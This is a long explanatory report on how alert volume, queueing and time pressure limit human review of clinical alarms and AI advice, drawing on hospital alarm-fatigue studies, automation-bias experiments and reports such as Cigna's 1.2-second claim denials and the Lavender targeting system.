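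If that pattern holds, an early alert helps less than an average slope suggests. Patients whom the model flags before any clinician is worried will usually look like cases of possible sepsis, and at a PPV of 13% to 26% most of them do not have it. A reviewer probably has hours to repeat these patients' measurements and wait for a blood result, and unneeded antibiotics are themselves harmful. The patients who need treatment within minutes are mostly those whose blood pressure has already fallen, and many of them need it before a sepsis model has enough data to score them.

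## How alert volume uses up reviewers' time

A four-hour review window is only useful if the reviewer is free to start. If a nurse has three earlier alerts to check and each takes ten minutes, a fourth alert loses half an hour of its window before she looks at it. When most alerts are false, as with the Epic sepsis models, she spends most of that half hour on patients who did not need review.

### The capacity condition

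Over any period, the number of items to review (V) multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth (L) must not exceed the reviewer time available (C). Naito (2026) writes this as V × L ≤ C in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions such as patent offices that receive growing numbers of AI-written submissions. If V × L exceeds C, some items get no review or each gets a shallower one. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but institutions seldom know their own L and C.

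Hospitals can fall far short of this condition. *Utilizing Data and Alarm Champions to Enhance Alarm Management* (2024) describes a children's unit where each clinician heard an alarm every 3 to 4 minutes. Even a clinician who did nothing else would have only 3 to 4 minutes for each alarm, while the nurse in the invented sepsis case spent 12 minutes on inspection alone.

### A simple queue

Meeting the capacity condition isn't enough, because alerts arrive unevenly. The simplest model of a waiting line has one reviewer, who takes alerts in order of arrival. Alerts arrive at random, on average *a* per hour, and the reviewer completes on average *c* per hour when busy. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

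As long as *a* is less than *c*, a new alert finds on average a/(c − a) others ahead of it, counting the one under review. The reviewer has to finish those and then the new one, at 1/c hours each. The mean time from arrival to completion is therefore

(a/(c − a) + 1) × 1/c = 1/(c − a).

The time to completion also follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of finishing within the window W is

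F = 1 − exp(−(c − a)W).

For a reviewer who completes 6 alerts an hour (10 minutes each) and a window of 30 minutes, this gives:

| Alerts per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Alerts ahead, on average | Mean time to completion | Finished within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.2 | 12 min | 92% |
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 20 min | 78% |
| 5 | 83% | 5 | 60 min | 39% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 11 | 120 min | 22% |

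Every row meets the capacity condition. At 5 alerts an hour, the reviewer averages ten free minutes an hour, yet most reviews finish too late. To finish 90% of reviews in time, the reviewer could take only about 1.4 alerts an hour and would be idle for more than three quarters of the shift. A manager who saw that much idle time would probably assign more work.

The model's formula is too optimistic for a ward because it leaves out nurses' other duties and bursts of alarms. Other duties make nurses' real *c* lower than the length of a check implies, and one unstable patient can set off dozens of alarms. The model also leaves out that people under pressure hurry or skip checks, which shortens the queue but makes the reviews worse.

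Some alarms also stop without anyone silencing them. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that this happened with 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms in the unit, but the stored data did not show whether staff had helped the baby before the alarm stopped.

The most important omission is that nurses don't take alarms in order. Suppose one of the 5 alerts an hour is urgent, and the nurse recognises it at once and stops whatever she is doing to review it. Urgent alerts then wait only for each other, as if just one alert an hour arrived, and she finishes 92% of them within 30 minutes instead of 39%. The other four wait longer. This works only if she can tell which alert is urgent before reviewing it, and whether nurses can do so is the main dispute about alarm research.

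### What the cameras recorded in Philadelphia

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency of people who hear many false or unimportant alarms to respond to later ones slowly or not at all. It appears readily in psychology experiments. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) looked for it in a children's hospital in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They put up to six cameras in patients' rooms, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, and recorded 5,070 alarms. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half were on a general ward.

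A correct alarm counted as actionable if staff acted on it or should have. By that standard, 87.1% of alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care and 99.0% of those on the ward needed no action. On the ward, 61% of the alarms were false, mostly because of oxygen and breathing sensors. In intensive care, three quarters were correct, but most of the correct ones needed no action. Better sensors would therefore help the ward more than intensive care.

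The researchers timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, when an alarm sounded with no clinician inside. In intensive care, the median was 3.3 minutes, and a quarter of responses took more than 14.4 minutes. On the ward, the median was 9.8 minutes, and a quarter took more than 22.4 minutes. These times don't include the inspecting, deciding and acting that followed.

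Responses slowed as non-actionable alarms from the same child accumulated:

| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

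On the ward the median barely moved, and was even lowest in the noisiest group. The slowest responses are where the delay shows up.

The noisiest groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the differences between the two noisier groups were not statistically significant. Bonafide and colleagues also had too few nurses to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. The slower responses could therefore have arisen without fatigue, because in a simple queue even a reviewer who never tires responds more slowly when more alarms arrive.

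The same team then ran a larger study, published in 2017, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. This time they could adjust for many factors at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, and an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference to response time. This weakens the earlier study's most direct evidence for fatigue, at least for fatigue that builds up within hours.

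Nurses seem to respond more slowly when they have more patients. Those with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6. Two other findings could reflect fatigue that builds up gradually. Nurses with at least a year of experience took 8.8 minutes, compared with 4.4 for newer ones, and responses became slightly slower with each hour of the shift. But experienced nurses may also have learned which alarms can wait.

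### Fatigue or good triage

The nurses may have had good reason to ignore alarms. They responded to actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. No slow response endangered any of the 100 children, and Bonafide told HealthDay, in *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), that the nurses' "intuition was correct".

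Nurses could not have answered every alarm. Each filmed child set off about 21 alarms an hour, so a nurse with three such children who spent one minute on each alarm would need 64 minutes in every hour, and only one alarm in 235 would be actionable. Other patterns in the data also suggest that nurses were using judgement. They took 11.7 minutes to respond when family members were in the room and 6.3 minutes when they were not, which makes sense if a parent will call for help. They also responded twice as fast to children who had already had an alarm that needed intervention.

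Nurses at another children's hospital gave similar reasons when researchers asked them to think aloud. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), nurses noticed 45 alarms from outside a patient's room and went in for 15. For the other 30, they mostly said the alarm had been brief, a relative or colleague was with the child, or they had just checked the child themselves. Only 7% of all their responses involved an intervention.

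However, the observed responses came to just 36% of the alarms that the monitors recorded. Nobody knows how many of the others the nurses heard and dismissed, perhaps sensibly, and how many they never heard, because a record of response times doesn't show the difference. Some nurses said they could not hear one patient's monitor from another patient's room.

The Philadelphia evidence for good triage is also limited, because it covers only 50 actionable alarms. If nurses responded dangerously late to one in twenty, a sample of 50 would still include no such case about 8% of the time. The chance is higher if a nurse was already in the room for some of the alarms.

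The definition may also make nurses look more responsive than they are, because whether an alarm counts as actionable can depend on how quickly a nurse arrives. A nurse who arrives within a minute may reposition a child whose oxygen is low, and the alarm then counts as actionable. If she arrives ten minutes later, the oxygen may have recovered, so she does nothing and the alarm may not count. The 2015 definition is meant to prevent this by including alarms that should have led to action, but the reviewers had to judge that from video.

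An experiment with simulated patients points the other way. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (McFarlane, Doig and colleagues, 2018), 16 nurses worked four at a time in a mock 20-bed unit, each caring for five patients. They took a median of 8.12 minutes to respond to clinically important alarms. The result probably overstates the problem, because these nurses had less information than nurses on a real ward, who know their patients. Still, it suggests that good triage depends on context.

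To tell fatigue from good triage, researchers would have to stage critical alarms on real wards, at random times and without the nurses knowing. They would compare responses after hours with many false alarms and hours with few, at similar workloads. If nurses were fatigued, they would answer even critical alarms more slowly after many false ones. If they were triaging well, they would still answer critical alarms quickly and let only trivial ones wait. If they were simply working through a queue, they would respond slowly whenever they were busy, even after few false alarms.

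Hospitals have begun to stage such alarms. The Philadelphia researchers developed a test with simulated alarms for oxygen levels below 70%, which are life-threatening. AHRQ PSNet's *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (2023) summarises a study that used this kind of test to find out what helps staff respond. The factors that helped included a second notification, teamwork and direct sight, all of which give somebody another chance to notice if the first nurse is busy. The study did not set out to compare noisy hours with quiet ones, so it does not settle the dispute.

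Nurses' own accounts can't establish why they ignore alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, which were included regardless of quality. In one, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse might agree with that statement whether she silences alarms because she is exhausted or because she knows they are false. The reports of headaches, stress and exhaustion are better evidence of how alarms affect the nurses themselves.

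For now, workload and triage explain the Philadelphia response times better than short-term fatigue does. But a nurse who triages well can still respond late to the rare critical alarm that resembles the two hundred before it.

### Alerts inside the medical record

Doctors face a similar problem with interruptive alerts, which are pop-ups in the medical record that they must act on or dismiss before continuing. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of these alerts. At one large academic health system, they appeared 53,106 times a month for inpatients and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time.

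That is just under five seconds per alert. In total, the alerts take up less than half of one full-time job because hardly anyone reviews them. Giving each alert two minutes of thought would take about 1,770 hours a month, the working time of eleven full-time clinicians. The health system meets the capacity condition because L has shrunk to the time it takes to close a window.

A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate, because overriding an alert can be the right decision. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including 15 clinicians who receive the alerts. One described warnings about an allergy to a drug that the patient had taken six times during the latest stay, and overriding those warnings is correct. Another said of the sepsis alert, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it". The sample may lean towards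 people with complaints, because only 4 of about 444 clinicians answered the first invitation and the researchers recruited the other 11 through colleagues' suggestions.

In interviews, the people who run the alerts explained why the volume stays high. Committees worry more about a missed event than about an unnecessary pop-up, and some add alerts after a safety incident or to satisfy a regulator. Changing an alert can take months. A member of the information systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. The people who approve alerts also don't spend their own time responding to them, which may be why they tolerate so many.

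### Which remedies save time

A remedy can reduce the number of alerts, make a larger share of them worth checking, or shorten each check. Reducing the number is easiest to measure, but it can do harm if it removes real alerts along with false ones.

In the worked example, suppose one alert in five is real and the hospital discards 40% of alerts at random. If 5 alerts arrive an hour, 3 remain after the cut. Only 60% of real cases still produce an alert, but the reviewer gets to 78% of those in time, so the share of all real cases reviewed in time rises from 39% to 47%. A random cut can therefore help an overloaded reviewer, but if only 3 alerts arrive an hour, the same cut lowers the share from 78% to 53%. Discarding the same number of alerts, but only false ones, would raise the share to 78% at 5 alerts an hour and to 88% at 3.

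Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports that lowering the oxygen alarm limit from 88% to 80% cut the number of alarms by 88%. A 15-second delay before the alarm sounded removed 71% of the rest, leaving less than 4% of the original number. The delay shortens the time available for review by 15 seconds and mostly removes alarms for brief dips that correct themselves. With the lower limit, staff aren't alerted until the patient is sicker, which could take much longer than 15 seconds if the patient is deteriorating slowly.

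Reducing the number of alarms can also make the information worse. *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* estimates that monitors for preterm babies would produce 53% fewer alarms if they averaged oxygen readings over 16 seconds instead of 2. But each alarm would last 2.15 times as long, so the total alarm time would stay the same, and the averaging would hide how severe the dips in oxygen were. Keeping the 2-second average and adding a 15-second delay removed 67% of alarms without blurring the readings.

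Custom limits improve accuracy more directly. A patient whose pulse is always high sets off alarms that are correct by the default limit but useless. However, setting custom limits takes time, and Bråberg and colleagues cite research showing that nurses often keep the defaults.

Software can also apply conditional rules, which hold back an alarm unless further conditions are met. Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, summarises a study by Yang and colleagues in which such rules cut the median number of alarms per patient day by 75% in a children's intensive care unit and by 82% in a second unit. The reduction was still 74% after two years, with no increase in events where care had to be escalated. This is good evidence that the rules reduce alarm volume but weaker evidence that they are safe, because a rare missed alarm might not show up in the count of escalations.

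Even a cut of this size leaves most alarms non-actionable. If 1% of a ward's alarms are actionable and the ward removes 75 non-actionable alarms from every 100, then 1 in 25 of the remaining alarms is actionable. The nurse has a quarter as many alarms to deal with but still has good reason to doubt each one.

Muting repeat alerts for a fixed period reduces volume without checking whether the muted alerts matter. In the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, muting left the Epic sepsis model little better than chance. Bråberg and colleagues describe a patient whose alarms staff had turned off after an operation and not turned back on. The patient went into respiratory distress unnoticed and died. Muting is safer if it ends automatically and if a clear worsening overrides it. Some of the Boston clinicians asked instead for a way to set an alert aside and return to it, or to go through several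 together. Setting an alert aside keeps it in the queue, but is suitable only when the window for responding is longer than the delay.

Sending each alert to the person best placed to act reduces the load on everyone else. One of the Boston clinicians complained that doctors had to order antiseptic wipes that a nurse could have ordered. The Philadelphia hospital changed its default alarm limits and used new software to send alarms to nurses' smartphones. *Pediatric Patient Safety Learning Laboratory to Reengineer Continuous Physiologic Monitoring Systems*, a project summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports 21% fewer notifications and a 59% improvement in response to alarms. The hospital made these changes together, so nobody can say how much the routing contributed. The lower volume alone may explain much of the improvement. In the worked example, cutting alerts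 by 21% from 5 an hour would raise the share finished in time from 39% to 64%.

**More informative alerts.** In the 2015 Philadelphia study, the text message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so she had to walk to the room to find out what was wrong. McFarlane and colleagues tested a wearable device that showed nurses what each alarm meant. The median response time to important alarms fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes, although the device did not reduce the number of alarms. The lead author worked for Philips, and the result comes from a simulation with 16 nurses, so the device still needs testing on a real ward. The size of the effect is plausible, though. In the worked example, shortening each check from 10 minutes to 7.5 helps as much as reducing the alerts from 5 an hour to 3.

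Elmore (2025), in *A Systems Engineering Approach to Improve Alarm Management and Nurse Mental Workload*, found that after a redesign of alarm management for one unit, the accuracy of nurses' responses rose by 37% on average and their frustration fell by 42%. Accuracy is a more useful measure than speed, since a nurse can respond quickly to the wrong alarm.

Any of these gains can disappear if the number of alerts keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from the argument, because the number of patients limits the volume. But the number of alerts per patient can still grow, as it does when committees add rules and seldom retire them. A hospital could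 prevent this by setting a fixed limit on alerts per clinician, so that anyone who proposes a new alert has to name an old one to remove.

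## What reviewers do when they have only seconds or minutes

When a queue has used up most of the review window, the reviewer must either finish late or check less. Checking less reduces accuracy. Several experiments suggest that, when an AI system gives advice, much of this loss occurs in cases where the advice is wrong, which are the cases the reviewer is there to catch.

### Deciding on less evidence

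People tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A common explanation is that people collect evidence gradually. Each glance at an X-ray or a patient's chart gives a hint, which is sometimes misleading. The person keeps a running total of these hints and decides when it clearly favours one answer or when time runs out. Misleading hints tend to cancel out over many glances, so a longer look is more reliable.

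A machine's answer gives one side of the total a head start. Suppose that evidence for the right answer grows at an average rate v, and that the random error in the total has a spread of s√T after T seconds. With a head start of h, the chance of deciding correctly at time T is

Φ((vT + h)/(s√T)) if the machine is right, and Φ((vT − h)/(s√T)) if it is wrong,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The evidence grows in proportion to T and the random error only in proportion to √T, so the head start matters less as time passes. With invented values of v = 0.4, s = 1 and h = 1, the formula gives:

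| Time to decide | Correct without a machine | Correct when the machine is right | Correct when the machine is wrong | Correct overall, if the machine is right in 85% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 66% | 92% | 27% | 82% |
| 4 seconds | 79% | 90% | 62% | 86% |
| 9 seconds | 88% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| 25 seconds | 98% | 99% | 96% | 98% |

Extra time matters mainly when the machine is wrong. A reviewer with one second catches about a quarter of the machine's errors and has an overall accuracy of 82%, below the 85% that the machine would have scored alone.

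Relying on the AI's answer is a sensible response to a short deadline. *Deciding Fast and Slow*, a 2020 paper on bias in AI-assisted decisions, draws on earlier work that treats *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer you see, as a reasonable trade-off between time and accuracy. Adjusting away from that answer takes effort, and people stop once they reach something plausible. Relying on the AI in this way is harmful mainly when an organisation counts on the reviewer as an independent check.

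*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured how much evidence people collect before deciding whether a bag is safe. In the experiment, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. After a fifth of a second the program hid the image, except for a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse. Those with 10 seconds per bag got 90.4% right and those with 5 seconds got 83.7%. When a bag held no weapon, the 5-second group uncovered less of the image before answering. If time ran out, the program recorded the bag as harmless, so a screener who was too slow let any weapon in it through.

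Hurrying can reduce accuracy more when the work is harder. *The PERFORM Study* compared AI models with resident doctors on obstetric and gynaecological cases. The residents got 73.2% right without a time limit and 49.6% with one. Adjusted for question difficulty, their timed score was 56.5%. They had no AI advice, so the drop shows only the effect of hurrying.

### AI advice under a time limit

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested the effect of time on anchoring with 47 people recruited online, who predicted whether school students would pass a course. The participants practised on 15 cases and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each of 36 test cases. In 8 of these, a correct AI prediction had been reversed. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The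 estimated gain was one percentage point per extra second, but the experiment was too small to measure it precisely (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8 points).

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens by following written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with one that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when they overran. Some saw the AI's advice at once, while others answered first and could then revise. The table leaves out a fourth group that saw a mixture.

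| | No timer: time per puzzle | No timer: accuracy | No timer: agreed with inferior or wrong advice | Timer: time per puzzle | Timer: accuracy | Timer: agreed with inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 s | 66% | – | 44 s | 51% | – |
| AI advice first | 76 s | 77% | 41% | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 s | 79% | 36% | 55 s | 76% | 44% |

When the advice was on screen from the start, the timer raised agreement with inferior or wrong advice from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy fell by only three points, partly because most of the advice was good and an inferior medicine still earned half a mark. A manager who tracked only speed and accuracy would conclude that the timer had nearly halved the time the work took, with little loss of accuracy. The 59% overstates the danger, though, because it includes agreement with medicines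 that would have worked.

In their smaller experiment, with 159 participants, agreement with inferior or wrong advice was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, which was not a significant increase (p = 0.13). These participants switched between timed and untimed blocks, and they kept up the pace after the timer was removed, which blurred the comparison. Reviewers who learn to hurry on busy nights might also keep hurrying on quiet ones, but 20 minutes of puzzles is too short a test to show whether they do.

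Pathologists were harder to sway. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside the image. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it correctly placed the share above or below 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

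In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), someone whose unaided estimate had been on the right side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. The rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each). The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread in both, the difference could easily be due to chance.

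The 7% understates how often specialists who were initially right gave in to wrong advice, because its denominator includes cases where the AI was right and cases where the specialist was wrong from the start. But nobody did the task twice without the AI, and some estimates close to the 25% threshold would have crossed it anyway. The specialists also followed the AI from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good in deciding which side of the threshold a sample fell on, even though it brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

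Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data at greater length in *Stuck on Suggestions*, estimating how much weight the specialists gave to their own earlier estimates and to the AI's. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for their own estimates and 0.41 for the AI's. With it, they were 0.50 and 0.48. The ten-second limit thus made the specialists rely more on the AI, though they still gave their own estimates slightly more weight. Specialists with more years of experience relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues caution that pathologists may behave differently at work, where they normally face a pile of cases rather than a countdown on each one.

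In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether both photos showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most after the 2-second views, but they did not accept its errors significantly more often under time pressure. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence on AI errors supports. Each participant saw only two system errors at each speed, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The photos had also disappeared before the system's answer appeared, and participants could not look at them again. On average, people working with the system were less accurate than the system alone.

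Time pressure can make people rely on AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) used spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, and separated the time people had for a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of having less time for the first answer varied by task. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to reconsider.

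This result is consistent with the head-start account. People who see the machine's answer first start from it, while people who have already answered start from their own answer and, with a short deadline, are more likely to keep it even when it is wrong. This supports the recommendation in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that reviewers record their own answer first. Answering first can take substantially longer, though. Under the timer, the alien puzzles took 55 seconds that way and 41 seconds with the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues also found that some participants consistently agreed with bad advice. In an exploratory analysis, answering first raised this group's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% under time pressure, while the other participants did about equally well either way.

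People who agree with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw an incorrect AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Other doctors, who never saw the AI's output, made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Difficult cases mislead both people and AI, so an experiment without such a comparison group will overstate automation bias.

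Wrong AI advice can lower reviewers' accuracy more than correct advice raises it. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* gained 3 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 7 when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right in more than 70% of cases. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice, though only three of the studies it covers support this.

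### Short reviews at work

Hospital software records *alert dwell time*, the time between an alert appearing and a clinician dismissing it. In *Alert dwell time* (2016), McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues found a median of 8 seconds across 25,965 drug interaction warnings, compared with an average of just under five seconds for pop-ups at the academic health system that Khan and Schnipper describe. In the 2016 study, resident doctors took longer than other prescribers. Prescribers spent less time on the ten most common warnings than on warnings that appeared only once, which could be because they knew the common warnings well or because they had stopped reading them.

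Patent examiners have hours for each application, and their decisions still change when they get less time. In the United States, examiners who are promoted get less time for each application. Naito cites research showing that after promotion they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less valid on average. Frakes and Wasserman, the law professors who studied these promotions, followed the same examiners from one grade to the next, so the result does not simply reflect a difference between strict and lenient examiners. Promoted examiners also have more experience, which could explain faster searches and perhaps more grants, but is unlikely to explain why the patents are worse.

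Refusing a patent takes more work than granting one, because the examiner has to find the earlier invention and explain why it matters. Hurried examiners therefore err towards granting. In other organisations, refusing may be easier.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether Cigna covered the claimed test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis, and sent mismatches to a doctor to sign. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

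Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It later added that the system checks the codes for common, low-cost procedures, and that it denies nobody care because the check happens after treatment. But the patient may still have to pay the bill. Cigna gave a reasonable defence of using software to match codes, but did not explain what the doctor's signature adds.

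The reported reviews of military targets lasted longer and had much more serious consequences. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. Its sources were unnamed intelligence officers. One of them described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

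The army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives. Both accounts could be true, because the army's reply concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did.

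If the officers' account is accurate, what the check covers is more worrying than how short it is. An officer who only confirms that the target is a man can catch the system marking a woman by mistake, but even ten minutes of this check would not show that the man has the same name as a militant or was given a militant's old phone.

### What a short review time proves

The time a reviewer spends limits how much they can read. Most adults read about four words a second, so they can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. A reviewer could see in that time that two codes don't match, but could not read a patient's history. A short review time can therefore disprove a specific claim about what the review included.

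A short review time can't show that the reviewer failed to consider the case, because some cases need only a few seconds, such as an allergy warning about a drug the patient has already taken several times.

An average review time of 1.2 seconds could mean that a doctor glanced at every claim, or that the doctor spent a full minute on 2% of the claims and no time on the rest. The second approach might be sensible if somebody had picked out the right 2%. To tell these apart, an auditor needs the time spent on each case and a record of whether the reviewer opened the documents that the decision depends on.

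Long review times are also weak evidence of a good review. The longest dwell time that McDaniel and colleagues recorded was 4,913 seconds, or 82 minutes, and the reviewer presumably wasn't reading the warning for all of that time. Even careful thought doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on how people rely on AI, participants with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong.

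An auditor could check whether reviewers slow down when the AI is wrong. If they spend the same few seconds on every case, they probably haven't noticed a difference between good and bad outputs. Slowing down suggests attention but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues in which people spent extra time on incorrect AI recommendations but were still less accurate on them.

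### Testing reviewers against known errors

A direct test of reviewers is to plant errors in their ordinary work and count how many they catch. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The planted items have to arrive at the usual pace and look like the rest, or the test will measure how people work when they know they are being watched. In a hospital, somebody also has to intercept the planted item before it affects a patient's treatment.

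Such tests need a fair number of errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 errors, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. Pooling a team's results gives a more precise average, but that average may hide one member who approves everything.

An easier test is to compare the override rate with the machine's known error rate. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers override a share *o*, they catch at most *o/e* of its errors, even if every override is correct. For example, if a system is wrong in 10% of cases, as *+972* reported of Lavender, and reviewers reject 1% of its outputs, they catch at most a tenth of its errors, however long they spend on each output. The organisation has to measure the error rate separately from these reviews, for example by having a second team examine a random sample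 without a deadline.

Comparing reviewers' rejection rate with the system's error rate can show that they are missing errors, but it cannot confirm that they are catching them. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers reject 10% of its outputs at random, they will catch only about a tenth of the errors. High override rates are equally ambiguous, because many of the alerts that clinicians dismiss should be dismissed.

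Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are, because they may be easier to spot than the machine's own. In the student experiment, 8 cases had planted errors, and the AI was wrong in 7 of the other 28, or 25%. Participants disagreed with it in only about 10% of those 28 cases at every time limit, so they caught at most 40% of its natural errors. With 25 seconds, they caught 67% of the planted ones. The researchers planted errors only in medium-difficulty cases that the AI had originally gotten right and a trained participant could solve. Some of the natural errors were probably impossible to catch, because ten facts about a student do not determine whether the student passes.

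*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this gap for software with the *coincident-failure ratio*, which is a checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors divided by the checker's miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means the checker's blind spots are unrelated to the machine's, and a higher ratio means they overlap. In the student experiment, participants with 25 seconds missed 33% of the planted errors and at least 60% of the natural ones, a ratio of at least 1.8. Testing them only on planted errors would have made them look like much better reviewers than they were.

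An organisation can also use planted errors to measure how much time a competent review takes, by repeating the test at different time limits or workloads. The catch rate should rise with the time available and then level off. The point where it levels off gives an estimate of how long reviewers need to inspect and decide, the two parts of the required review time that click logs measure worst. If it levels off at a low rate, more time will not help, and the reviewers need better information or more training.

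## Delays between recognising deterioration and calling for help

Hospital staff often recognise that a patient is getting worse and then wait before calling for help. In *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?*, Shearer, Marshall and colleagues (2012) interviewed 91 nurses and doctors at four Melbourne hospitals about cases where a patient met the criteria for calling the rapid response team but staff called late or not at all. Of these staff, 76% had been quite or very concerned, and 69% had recognised that the patient met the criteria, so most of them would have passed a test of whether reviewers notice errors.

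### Four points of failure

Failure to escalate can mean that staff did not measure the patient's vital signs, did not record them, did not recognise what they meant, or did not call for help.

*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff monitor patients and call for help. In one study, nurses checked vital signs in 52% of their interactions with patients, and all five of the main signs in only 21% of cases. Staff recorded breathing rate least often, only 14% to 17% of the time in most studies. A blank in the record could mean that the nurse skipped the measurement or took it without writing it down.

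Staff can also fail to recognise deterioration, even though early warning scores need only simple addition. In one study that Difonzo covers, staff got the NEWS total wrong for 18.9% of patients, and they made more mistakes when the score was high. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* reports that staff at a Danish hospital followed the whole escalation protocol in only 12 of 144 cases that ended in a serious adverse event. Monitoring was late in 81% of those 144 cases.

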